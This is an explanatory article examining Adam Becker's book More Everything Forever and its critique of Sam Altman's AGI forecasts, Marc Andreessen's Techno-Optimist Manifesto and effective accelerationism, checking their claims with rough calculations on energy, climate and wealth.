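# Adam Becker's critique of Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen and effective accelerationism

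## Becker's book and its main argument

Adam Becker is an American science journalist and astrophysicist. Basic Books published his second book, *More Everything Forever*, on 22 April 2025. It attacks the futures that technology billionaires have described for humanity, such as a million people living on Mars, minds that outlive their bodies, and machines far more intelligent than people. Becker thinks these futures are implausible and would be bad if they happened. He also thinks belief in them already does harm, because very rich people act on it and much of the public assumes they know what they are talking about.

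Becker, who writes about AI as a reporter, earned a doctorate in computational cosmology at the University of Michigan in 2012. His thesis was on what we can learn about the early universe from the present arrangement of matter. His website lists fellowships at the Santa Fe Institute and the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, and articles for the New York Times, Scientific American and Quanta. His first book, *What Is Real?* (2018), is about the meaning of quantum physics.

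Becker came to the subject as a science-fiction reader. He told the journalist Gil Duran, in Duran's *Scientist Destroys Elon Musk's Mars Fantasy*, that as a boy he believed the future had to be in space, but gave up this belief as he grew older. In an interview for Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, he recalled first hearing in college about Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who did most to popularise the idea of a technological "singularity". Becker thought such ideas were bad but had few followers. Then billionaires started funding the people who held them. By that time he had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he found the same ideas accepted almost without question.

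### Subjects and terms

Much of the book is about space colonies, mind uploading and longtermism rather than AI. Elon Musk wants a million people on Mars by 2050, in a colony that could survive if supply rockets stopped coming. Jeff Bezos wants a trillion people living in giant space stations. Kurzweil expects people to escape death by uploading their minds into computers. Becker also criticizes longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Its advocates at Oxford received money from Silicon Valley donors. If the future could hold trillions of lives, and value is a quantity to add up, then the people alive now look like a small part of the total, a way of counting that Becker finds alien.

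The book presents Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as the leading promoter of the idea that AI will soon deliver abundance. Duran remembers the book opening with Altman, but the political scientist Henry Farrell, in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025), says it opens with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist best known for warning that AI could kill everyone. Farrell adds that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen represents the pursuit of growth. Dan Falk notes in Undark's *A Skeptical Look at Grand Designs for the Future* (2025) that Andreessen believes the Earth could easily support 50 billion people. Becker told Truthdig that Andreessen was his "least favorite person in the entire book". Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" belongs to this strand of thought, as does effective accelerationism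 (e/acc), an online movement begun in 2022 that treats faster technological growth as a moral aim.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Definitions vary, and Becker counts this against the idea. He told Duran that nobody had ever given a good definition of AGI, and he called the one in OpenAI's charter "impoverished" because it measures a machine against economically productive activity. He said people do many things that matter but earn nothing, such as taking a walk with a friend.

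*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The *singularity* is a predicted point at which self-improving AI transforms human life in ways no one can forecast. In this scenario, an AGI designs a better version of itself, that version does the same, and the makers lose control of the process. Kurzweil expects the singularity in about 2045. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend.

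People who think advanced AI may well destroy humanity are often called *doomers*, usually by those who disagree with them. An *accelerationist*, in this dispute, wants AI and other technology developed as fast as possible with few restraints. Becker's targets include both camps. The publisher's longer description of his book *More Everything Forever* (2025) lists the fear that a rogue AI will exterminate humanity among the obsessions that crowd out work on climate change.

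### Sources and dates

Becker explained his method in StarTalk's *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*. He read what technology executives and their defenders had written, including long essays and books on why a future of superintelligent AI was inevitable. He judged claims within his own expertise himself. For biology and less familiar areas of physics, he read further and interviewed specialists. He also asked the chief executives for interviews, telling them that the book would take a critical look at them, and "almost all of them said no". A couple nearly agreed, then changed their minds.

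Becker did not name the people who refused to be interviewed, or any who accepted. "Almost all" leaves room for an exception, but nothing in his account indicates that he interviewed Altman, Andreessen, Musk, Bezos, Kurzweil or Yudkowsky. When his hosts pointed out that he could not know what was on the executives' minds, Becker answered that one can read enough of their work to have a chance of inferring it. Essays and interviews given to other journalists are good evidence of what Altman and Andreessen have claimed in public, but weaker evidence of why they claimed it, which Becker discusses at length.

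The book's evidence on AI ends in 2024. Becker told Tech Policy Press editor Justin Hendrix in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (2025) that he turned in the final edits two or three days before the US election of November 2024. After that he could change only a word or two here and there, such as to describe JD Vance as the elected vice president rather than a running mate. Anything Becker has said about later AI systems therefore comes from his interviews and articles. The publisher lists a paperback of *More Everything Forever* (2027) for 26 January 2027 but mentions no new material.

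Becker asked ChatGPT whether the Great Wall of China was the only artificial structure visible from Spain. It replied that others were visible too, including the Eiffel Tower and the skyscrapers of Dubai. Ashley Yeager recounts the exchange in Science News' *Tech billionaires' vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*, along with Becker's view that such errors will continue until an AI truly grasps how words connect to the concepts they stand for. The exchange is good evidence that a chatbot from 2024 or earlier could make absurd mistakes, but Becker's prediction needs a separate argument about meaning and understanding, which no single wrong answer can provide.

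### The ideology of technological salvation

Becker argues that an "ideology of technological salvation" connects Mars colonies, digital immortality and AGI. In *Um, Yeah, We're Not Colonizing Mars*, his summary of the book, he describes it as the belief that technology can solve every problem, even social and political ones such as strife in the Middle East. The ideology also includes the beliefs that growth must continue without end and that technology can overcome every human limit.

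Becker's usual example of the belief that technology solves everything is climate change. He told Hendrix that Altman has suggested building a superintelligent AGI and then asking it for three things that would together fix the climate. "There's no genie inside a computer that will grant us three wishes," Becker writes in the book, as quoted by Science News. He argues that the world already has most of the technology it needs, with machines for pulling carbon out of the air the main exception, but lacks political agreement. He told Hendrix that a superintelligence could supply that agreement only by taking over the world, "and we don't want that".

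On growth, for example, Bezos warns that humanity will "stagnate" if it stays on Earth, so he wants room for a trillion people. But Becker told Hendrix that energy use has grown by something like 3% a year for the last few centuries. At that rate, he said, people would be using all the energy on Earth in a couple of hundred years and the entire output of the Sun a thousand years later.

A rough calculation supports his claim. At 3% annual growth, energy use increases by a factor of R in ln R / ln 1.03 years. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, some 8,700 times as much. Energy use growing at 3% a year would reach that level in roughly 300 years. It would reach the Sun's total output, about 19 trillion times present human use, in roughly 1,000 years.

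Becker's hosts on StarTalk objected that computers keep getting more efficient, so progress in computing may need less energy than the curve suggests. Efficiency could weaken the link between economic growth and energy use, and Becker's calculation assumes that the link holds. But if energy use keeps compounding, it reaches the same limit however efficient computers become. The calculation shows that such growth can't continue forever, but it is a weak argument against someone who only wants faster growth for the next fifty years.

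Death is the clearest example of a limit to be transcended. Kurzweil expects the singularity to bring uploaded minds. He bases this on a general "law of accelerating returns", which extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and which he traces back to the beginning of the universe. Becker answers that Moore's law held because chip companies decided to keep the doublings going and spent more and more money on each one, not because it was a law of nature. The trend has now ended or is about to, depending on whom you ask and how you define it.

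Becker traces the ideology to misread science fiction, Christian apocalyptic movements and racist pseudoscience. The last of these bears most directly on AI. In his summary, he argues that believers in a godlike AI treat intelligence as one measurable trait, much like an IQ score, that a machine could increase without limit, and that this view has a long history in eugenics. Ugly origins do not make a claim false, so Becker has to show separately that it is wrong. He concedes as much about the religious parallel, telling Duran that his complaint about the singularity is "that it looks like it's a religion and it's wrong".

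### The argument, step by step

Early in the book, as Hendrix put it to him, Becker claims that whoever sets the terms of conversation about the future gains power in the present. Becker writes in his summary that Musk has used the supposed need to colonise Mars as an excuse to ignore worker safety at SpaceX, and that Bezos has called his space plans the most important use of his fortune, ahead of problems on Earth. Each man sets a distant goal, puts it ahead of a present duty and decides what the goal requires. This part of the argument would hold even if their visions were sound, because accurate predictions can also give power to the people who make them.

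Becker next argues that the visions lack scientific support. His strongest case is Mars, where the gravity is too low, the radiation is too high, there is no air to breathe and the soil contains toxic perchlorates. Mars would also make a poor lifeboat, because Earth would still be the better place to live after a catastrophe. Mammals survived the asteroid strike that killed the dinosaurs, and no mammal could survive unprotected on Mars today. Musk's timetable is also unrealistic. Becker points out that no space mission has ever carried more than eight people. Even if a rocket could hold a hundred and one left every day, as Musk has proposed, moving a million people would take about 27 years, which would miss the 2050 target even if launches had begun the day the book came out.

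Becker makes a different kind of argument about AI. If intelligence is many abilities rather than one quantity, then the phrase "making itself smarter" has no clear meaning when applied to a machine, and the predicted step from AGI to superintelligence, and from there to the singularity, loses its basis. This is a real problem for anyone who treats runaway self-improvement as inevitable, but less of one for AGI itself, in the sense of AI that can do most intellectual work, because a machine could match people at one task after another even if intelligence is not a single quantity.

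Becker is more categorical about AI than about Mars. He told Truthdig that he is careful in the book to say that people might never live on Mars, rather than that they never will, and that nobody can do it now or in the foreseeable future. When he and Hendrix discussed Altman's forecast of AGI within four years, Becker said it would not arrive "in a meaningful way".

Finally, Becker argues that these visions persuade billionaires that doing good always lines up with their own financial interest. He told Hendrix that doing good is easy when you believe this. Someone who thinks their company will save humanity can regard every dollar it earns as a public benefit and every regulation as an obstacle to that goal.

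Becker told Duran that most of them really believe what they say, and that the money makes sincere belief more likely because people readily accept ideas that justify what they already want to do. On StarTalk he acknowledged that some are simply cynical. This psychology is plausible and would explain why a weak idea spreads among the rich, but it cannot show that the idea is weak, because people also profit from believing things that are true. The argument therefore depends entirely on the scientific step, and for AI his evidence for that step stops in 2024.

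Becker's remedy is political. Near the end of the book, he writes that the worst problems facing humanity are global warming, massive inequality and the risk of nuclear war, which he calls "social problems requiring social solutions". He closes by proposing a limit on how much money one person may have. When his StarTalk hosts suggested that the real target was the power that money buys, he agreed. His proposal does not depend on AI falling short, since the case for limiting owners' power would be stronger if one company did build a machine able to do everyone's work.

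## Sam Altman's claims about AGI

Becker repeatedly discusses three of Sam Altman's claims: that a superintelligence could easily deal with climate change, that OpenAI could capture much of the world's wealth, and that AGI will probably arrive by January 2029.

### Climate

Altman made the climate remark at Tel Aviv University on 5 June 2023, on stage with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Gan-El reported the event for the Israeli site Ynet in *OpenAI's chief scientist*. Becker played a clip of it to a Toronto audience in December 2025, and the exact words are in the transcript of *Infinity quest*, a podcast from MaRS, an innovation centre in the city. Altman said he was reluctant to say it because climate change was such a serious and hard problem, but he thought that dealing with it would "not be particularly difficult" for a superintelligence, once people had built one that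 was powerful enough. He and Sutskever imagined asking it how to make a lot of clean energy, capture carbon efficiently, and build a factory to do both on a planetary scale. Sutskever added that people would also ask it to carry out the plan.

These are the "three wishes" that Becker mocks. His main reply is that the obstacle is political persuasion. But he also told the Toronto audience that technology used to be one of the obstacles, because the world needed cheap green energy, and "now we have that". If cheap solar power removed one obstacle, even cheaper power could remove more. Countries find it hard to agree on cutting emissions partly because each pays for its own cuts while everyone shares the benefit. Where clean power costs less than coal, a country can switch out of self-interest, without a treaty.

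Clean power would have to become much cheaper for price alone to displace fossil fuels, though. A company that has already paid for a coal plant compares the full cost of a new solar farm with only the cost of the coal plant's fuel and upkeep. The owners of coal and oil would also still have a reason to resist cheap clean power. Becker told Hendrix that large companies have tried to slow, halt and reverse progress on the climate.

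Carbon capture is harder because it produces little that can be sold, so somebody has to pay for it however cheap it gets. Humanity emits roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Removing that much would cost $4 trillion a year at $100 a tonne, or $400 billion at $10 a tonne. The lower figure is less than half of what the United States spends on its military, and a few rich countries could pay it without anyone else's agreement. Nobody knows whether a $10 method is possible. Even a perfect machine would need about 125 kilowatt-hours to separate a tonne of carbon dioxide from air, so removing 40 billion tonnes would take about a sixth of the electricity the world now generates, and real machines need several times more.

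Becker therefore goes too far when he says that a superintelligence could solve global warming only by taking over the world. If the method were very cheap, a few countries could pay for it without an agreement among nearly all countries. His fear applies better to Sutskever's addition, in which a machine builds factories across the planet. The machine would either get permission from governments, which brings the politics back, or act without it.

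Becker also objects to the energy that companies use in the meantime. Altman's answer, as MIT Sloan quotes it, is that using even 1% of the world's electricity to train powerful AI would be "a massive win" if the AI helped people find carbon-free energy or capture carbon better. But the AI might not help, and much of the carbon dioxide from gas turbines that power it would stay in the air for centuries either way.

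Altman usually defends AI's energy use by citing the energy used per task. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At that rate, a billion queries a day would need only about 14 megawatts, the output of a small power station. According to Futurism, he has also argued that it takes 20 years of food to train a human. But the per-query figure excludes model training, and the effect on the climate depends on total emissions. Altman wants the total amount of AI to grow very fast, and in Rev's transcript *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he says the best course is to "flood the market".

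Altman hopes that fusion will supply the power. He put $375 million into the fusion company Helion in 2021, according to Popular Science's *Sam Altman*, and in January 2025 he claimed that "fusion's gonna work" within a few years (Fortune, 2025). In an interview with Takver (2026), *Tech Billionaires' AI Space Empire Fantasies*, Becker called Helion's target of a commercial plant by 2028 "delusional" and thought 40 years more realistic. He gave no calculation, and his training is in cosmology rather than reactor design. He also recalled that when an interviewer asked Altman for the best way to fight climate change, Altman called for easier permits for fusion plants. Permits are a political obstacle, so building even Altman's favourite technology requires some of the persuasion that Becker has in mind.

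Becker thinks such promises let companies burn as much fossil fuel as they like in the meantime. His best example is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who said the world would miss its climate goals anyway and should put its energy into AI. Altman said nothing like this in Tel Aviv, but OpenAI's actions are evidence against him. Takver notes that the company has turned to gas turbines to run data centres.

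### Wealth

Cade Metz's New York Times profile of Altman, *The ChatGPT King Isn't Worried, but He Knows You Might Be* (2023), is the source of the claim that OpenAI would build an AI powerful enough to "capture much of the world's wealth" and that Altman would then redistribute this wealth to the people. Gizmodo repeats the claim. The quoted words are Metz's summary of Altman's thinking rather than Altman's own, and Altman was not sure how the redistribution would work.

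Becker told Hendrix that Altman wanted OpenAI to end up with all of the world's wealth, "or nearly all of it". Altman had said "much" of it. Becker also left out the plan to give the money back, so anyone who heard only his version would think Altman had said he meant to keep everything.

Talking to Duran about Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Becker did acknowledge that Altman calls for regulation to spread the wealth of AI companies around the world. But he reads the essay as implying that one company, which Altman hopes will be OpenAI, would own almost everything and replace money with shares that give their holders no control. He thinks its chief executive or board would in effect rule the world.

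The figures in the essay don't support such a dark reading. Altman valued American companies at about $50 trillion and privately owned land at about $30 trillion, and assumed that both would roughly double in ten years. Companies would pay a yearly tax in new shares worth 2.5% of their value. On $100 trillion of company value, that comes to $2.5 trillion a year, or $10,000 for each of 250 million adults. A tax on land would bring the total to about $13,500 per adult. The plan covers companies in general and doesn't require one of them to own the rest.

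The public's stake would not stay small either. If a company issues 2.5% more shares every year, its original owners hold 1/1.025ⁿ of it after n years, which is about half after 28 years. Becker still has a point about control, because millions of people with a few shares each cannot easily act together, and many would sell. A founder with far fewer shares than the public holds in total could still run the company.

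Who redistributes the wealth also matters. In 2021 Altman proposed a tax, which a legislature could raise and a court could enforce. In the idea Metz described in 2023, OpenAI would capture the wealth and hand it out, so everyone else would depend on the company's goodwill. Becker's warning about a king of the world fits this later idea much better than the 2021 essay he was discussing.

Altman later wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that superintelligence should be cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". At the BlackRock summit he described intelligence as a utility that people would buy "from us on a meter", and warned that if it were scarce, it would go to the rich. Cheap access would help a lot of people, but buying intelligence this way would not give them control over the company selling it.

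By 2026 Altman was saying more about what governments should do. Fortune (2026) reported in March that he had acknowledged a drastic shift in the balance between labour and capital. In April he called for a "New Deal". Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported that critics called OpenAI's policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". A law that taxed OpenAI and gave the public a say in the company would answer much of Becker's complaint, but OpenAI gives up nothing by calling for one.

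### Timing

In a Bloomberg interview in early January 2025, Altman said, "I think AGI will probably get developed during this president's term," as quoted by NDTV. Donald Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. Altman admitted in the same interview that an earlier date he had given, 2025, was "totally random". Around the same time, he wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it".

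Becker told Hendrix that AGI is ill-defined, that general intelligence is not a thing, and that the companies will announce AGI whether or not they have it. Any of these claims could be true without the others. Machines can improve even if the term is vague, a machine could acquire many separate abilities one by one, and a company can exaggerate a real success.

Altman largely agrees that AGI is poorly defined. TIME quotes him as saying that it "has become a very sloppy term". OpenAI uses a scale of five levels, from chatbots up to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. In PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, Altman says that some people would call each level AGI. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* gives two more definitions that the company was using in January 2025. OpenAI's own was "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically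 valuable work", and the one in its agreement with Microsoft was AI that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A popular chatbot with enough advertising might meet the profit definition without coming close to meeting OpenAI's own.

Becker told Benjamin Riley, in *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, that the last chapter of his book describes a dinner with people who worked on AI in Silicon Valley. Everyone discussed how long AGI would take, but nobody had a definition of it. This is a good complaint about forecasts, but it also applies to Becker's own, because without a definition nobody can be sure that AGI isn't coming. Becker avoids this problem by choosing a meaning. He told Duran that AGI is really a dream from science fiction, with Commander Data from Star Trek as his model. That is a much harder target than OpenAI's. A machine could do most paid work and still be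 nothing like Data, and then Altman and Becker could both claim to have been right.

Forecasts about particular tasks are easier to check. Dave Karpf, a critic of AI hype, quotes Altman's prediction in *Moore's Law for Everything* that within five years "computer programs that can think" would read legal documents and give medical advice. Chatbots were doing both long before the five years ended in 2026, though whether chatbots think is still debatable. Altman also expected machines to do assembly-line work within ten years, or by 2031.

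In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman wrote that an AI model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Steady gains would soon become unaffordable if prices stayed constant, but Altman also says the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. If training costs fell as fast, a fixed budget would add the same amount of intelligence each year.

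Becker rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. He told Riley that a world-class string theorist would not necessarily make a good AI researcher, even with training. In *Infinity quest* he traced the definition of intelligence in "Sparks of AGI", a 2023 paper on an early version of GPT-4, to eugenics. The string theorist example supports his view better than the link to eugenics does. The scaling laws that Altman relies on are best at predicting how well a model guesses the next piece of text. Inferring a single level of intelligence from that takes a further step, and a model can improve a lot at one kind of work and very little at another.

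Becker's prediction that the companies will announce AGI regardless has a mixed record. In January 2025, when rumours spread that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, Altman told his followers to lower their expectations, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*. Five months later, though, he opened *The Gentle Singularity* by announcing that "the takeoff has started", and he stretched his terms in the way Becker expects. He called the use of current AI tools to help build better ones "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", while conceding that this was not the same as an AI rewriting its own code. He also described the singularity as a time when "wonders become routine", which is much easier to reach than a point beyond which nobody can forecast.

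### AI progress since the book

In a follow-up call for *Infinity quest* at the end of 2025, Becker also said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were reaching the limits of their design and that the field needed a fundamentally different approach. He said someone might find one tomorrow, but he wouldn't bet on it. He cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, was close. In February 2026, Becker told Takver that an "AI god" was not going to happen.

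One of Becker's reasons was that GPT-2, an early language model, had needed thousands or perhaps millions of times more text than a person could read in a lifetime. That estimate is far too high. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 40 gigabytes of text, or some 7 billion words. Someone who reads for an hour a day at 250 words a minute reads about 380 million words in 70 years, so GPT-2's training text was closer to 18 times that amount. Becker's comparison with babies is better, since children learn to talk after hearing perhaps tens of millions of words. People clearly learn language from far fewer words than these models do, but we can infer little from that about how capable the less efficient method can become.

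The evidence from 2026 goes against the idea that AI progress was about to stall. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The result means that for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximation methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory, a result known as L = BPL.

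These proofs are strong evidence against Becker's view that predicting the next item in a sequence would leave AI far short of human abilities. Progress did not stop where he expected, whether OpenAI changed the design of its models or developed the old one further. Altman's June 2025 forecast that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" has come true. Becker can reasonably distrust a company that announces AGI, but anyone can check the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, because it has a version for Lean, a program that checks every step.

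Proving theorems is a narrow skill, however, and OpenAI reports more modest results for ordinary research work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given in October, up from 23% in March. The task lengths are based on how long a person would take. Researchers may give agents the tasks they expect them to manage, so the success rate on all such work could be lower. Still, the measured rate doubled in seven months, which does not look like an AI winter.

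The same figures give Becker some support on general intelligence. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, a difference that would not show in a single number. But OpenAI published this result even though its agents failed more often than they succeeded, which is some evidence against his claim that companies will declare success regardless.

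None of this settles Altman's forecast, which has more than two years to run. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and neither a proof nor a few hours of research measures that. Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt in 2025 that he could easily imagine AI doing 30% to 40% of the tasks in the economy in the not very distant future, according to Fortune (2025). That would be an enormous change, but it would not meet OpenAI's threshold of most economically valuable work.

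## Andreessen's manifesto and effective accelerationism

Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023 on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm he co-founded. Altman once proposed a yearly payment to every American adult, but Andreessen (2023) wrote that paying everyone a basic income would reduce them to "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". Both men promise abundance from AI, but Andreessen expects markets to spread it and regards almost anything that slows AI down as an enemy.

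### The manifesto

Andreessen's first premise is that societies, "like sharks, grow or die". He counts three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Rich countries are losing population and natural resources have "sharp limits", so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going forever. He also claims that more technology can solve any "material problem", citing examples from starvation (the Green Revolution) to isolation (the Internet). If "material" covers isolation, he is using the word very loosely, and his claim comes close to what Becker calls the ideology of technological salvation.

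Andreessen attributes this growth to the "techno-capital machine", a term he takes from Nick Land, a British philosopher whose writings of the 1990s inspired accelerationism. He argues that competition pushes prices down, people spend what they save on other things, and entrepreneurs hire workers and build machines to supply those things. He thinks the cycle never has to stop because human wants are endless. It runs on intelligence and energy, and he wants to use each to increase the other and "drive them both to infinity". Land expected the process to escape human control and leave humanity behind, but Andreessen insists that the machine "works for us".

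AI matters to Andreessen because he thinks it would multiply intelligence. He calls it "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone" and thinks it could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He therefore argues that any slowing of AI leads to deaths, and he calls deaths that AI would have prevented if it had not been blocked "a form of murder".

Andreessen counts only the deaths caused by waiting, so he can't show that "any deceleration" is wrong. Delay can kill people, as when a needless year of paperwork holds up a drug that would save 10,000 lives a year. But he would also have to count deaths from releasing an AI too early, and a delay for testing could save lives overall.

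Andreessen writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology under names such as "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "existential risk", and says many of the ideas behind it come from Communism. He also lists among his enemies monopolies, central planning, the "know-it-all credentialed expert" and the precautionary principle, under which people hold back a new technology until they have good reason to think it safe.

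The manifesto ends with a list of 56 "patron saints", among them Adam Smith, Kurzweil, Land and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. The list also includes Filippo Marinetti, the Italian poet who founded Futurism and later helped write the founding manifesto of Fascism. Andreessen says technology must be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown", and tells readers only that he is paraphrasing "a manifesto of a different time and place". Artefacts of Writing's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto revisited* (2025) identifies the source as Marinetti's 1909 manifesto, with "poetry" changed to "technology". But the list also includes Bertrand Russell, who went to prison for opposing the First World War, so it is too mixed to prove a political allegiance.

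### Effective accelerationism

The first two names on the list are Twitter accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, whose owners helped start effective accelerationism (e/acc). According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, Beff Jezos introduced the movement in a tweet in May 2022 and called it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". The podcast Bankless introduced him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and quantum researcher who founded the AI startup Extropic. The movement's name plays on effective altruism (EA), whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have funded much of the research on AI risk.

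Andreessen knew the founders long before he wrote the manifesto. He joined them for a live audio discussion in March 2023, and diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) is a transcript of it. In the discussion, Verdon recalled that the group had bonded while "ripping on EAs and AI safety" and on people he thought wanted to control everyone else's lives.

Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, had set out the doctrine in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The essay starts from "dissipative adaptation", an idea of the physicist Jeremy England. When an outside source keeps feeding energy into matter, the matter can settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing that energy and giving it off as heat. Verdon concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turns it into entropy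 (roughly, disorder).

Life does this, Verdon argues, and copies itself to do more of it. Intelligence helps living things find more energy. In his view, companies and states are larger organisms made of people, and capitalism moves resources to the ones most useful to civilisation. He therefore calls capitalism a form of intelligence, an idea he credits to Land. He wants people to follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the process towards a "technocapital singularity".

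He uses this to argue against regulation, claiming that regulators rely on crude models of a system too complex to control and that their rules reduce variety. He supports the point about variety with Fisher's theorem from population genetics. In simplified form, the theorem is that natural selection raises average fitness faster when the members of a population differ more in fitness. This is a good argument for letting a hundred companies try a hundred kinds of battery, because most of them can fail without ruining the rest. But there is only one human civilisation, so the theorem is a poor guide to any technology that could harm everyone at once. Most e/acc supporters think AI is not such a technology, and they may be right, but Fisher's theorem is not evidence for or against that view.

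Verdon also writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". He calls himself a post-humanist and expects intelligence to leave biology behind to reach the stars. Many followers seem to want much less. One commenter in the discussion *What is up with e/acc* describes most of the movement as apolitical people who just like new technology and regard a ban on AI as they would a ban on penicillin. Another replies that many members, Verdon at least, see AI as humanity's successor.

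Andreessen adopts the economics of effective accelerationism but leaves out its post-humanism. He declares his belief in "accelerationism" and "embracing variance", and he describes markets as natural selection among ideas. He also calls the techno-capital machine "pro-human" and promises that people will always be the masters of technology. He derives nothing in the manifesto from thermodynamics, so refuting Verdon's physics would not refute Andreessen's economic argument.

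### Physics and the end of growth

Becker's book covers both Andreessen's manifesto and effective accelerationism. Karpf writes in *Book Review* that Becker explains the effective accelerationists' ideas more clearly than they often do themselves, then attacks their science and reasoning. Falk's review shows that the book discusses the manifesto's claim about 50 billion people, and the Common Dreams reviewer says it also discusses Land. But in his interviews with Hendrix, Truthdig and Takver, Becker did not discuss Verdon's use of thermodynamics, so the objections to it here should not be attributed to him.

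*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* places at the core of e/acc a supposed law of physics that favours ever more complex, intelligent and productive life. The mathematics behind it is sound. In one simple form, the Crooks fluctuation theorem states that

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

where ΔS is the entropy that a process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. A breaking egg produces a lot of entropy, so eggs break far more often than broken eggs reassemble.

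But the theorem compares a process with its reverse, and does not rank two different futures by how much entropy each produces. To tell which is more likely, you also need to know how easily matter can reach each one and how stable it is once there, and either factor can outweigh the entropy. Libraries rarely burn, for example, even though a burning library turns free energy into entropy much faster than one full of readers.

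Even if a tendency in nature is real, it does not follow that people should want to further it. A reader commenting on Verdon's notes made this point by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil.

Becker objects on scientific grounds that exponential growth always stops. Karpf quotes him writing in the book that the "fate of Moore's Law is the fate of all exponential trends" and that "they end, just as Moore himself said." Becker also argues that past innovation only looks exponential because people remember recent inventions in more detail than old ones. Andreessen, who relies on Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, partly concedes the point. He defines accelerationism as the deliberate pushing of technology "to ensure the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns". If people have to ensure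 it, it is a plan rather than a law of nature, which is what Becker says about Moore's law.

The limits are easiest to calculate for energy. Andreessen wants to raise the whole world to "the energy consumption level we have", then multiply energy use per person by 1,000, first in rich countries and then everywhere else. If "we" means Americans, who each use energy at an average rate of about 10 kilowatts, each person would use 10 megawatts, about as much power as 8,000 American homes draw in electricity.

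The table shows how long energy use would take to reach various levels if it grew at Becker's 3% a year from about 20 terawatts today. The calculation is rough and is not Becker's.

| Level of energy use | Terawatts | Years at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive today at the American level | 80 | 50 |
| Waste heat warms Earth as much as doubling its carbon dioxide | 1,900 | 150 |
| A thousand times the American level for everyone | 80,000 | 280 |
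| All the sunlight striking Earth | 174,000 | 310 |
| A thousand times the American level for 50 billion people | 500,000 | 340 |
| The Sun's whole output | 380 trillion | 1,030 |

Using the lower average for all rich countries would move Andreessen's targets by only about twenty years.

Andreessen's thousandfold increase would therefore require energy equal to nearly half the sunlight that reaches Earth, or almost three times all that sunlight with his population of 50 billion. He would get the energy from nuclear fission and fusion, which he calls "virtually unlimited" and free of emissions. But nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and reactors would add heat that Earth does not now receive.

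The 80,000 terawatts Andreessen asks for comes to about 157 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, some forty times the heating effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Earth already absorbs about 240 watts per square metre from the Sun, and a warm, wet atmosphere can send only about 300 back into space, so the planet would keep heating until the oceans evaporated. Becker was therefore right, at that level of energy use, when he told Takver that waste heat would "boil the oceans" if energy use kept growing.

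People could avoid this by using most of the energy away from Earth. Andreessen hopes to settle other planets, but he imagines the 50 billion people living on Earth. If his energy plan depends on space, it also depends on settlements Becker thinks are unworkable.

A better reply is that economic growth doesn't need this much energy. The United States uses slightly less energy than it did in 2000, and its economy produces over 60% more. In *More from Less* (Andreessen, McAfee and Chokshi, 2019), Andreessen and the economist Andrew McAfee discussed whether growth still has to come at nature's expense. Andreessen even quotes Buckminster Fuller's prediction in the manifesto that technology will let people "do everything with nothing".

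This reply works for economic growth but not for Andreessen's thousandfold increase, because he is calling for more energy itself. Even growth without extra energy becomes hard to imagine over long periods. At 2% a year, an economy would be about 400 million times larger after a thousand years, and it is hard to think what people would be buying.

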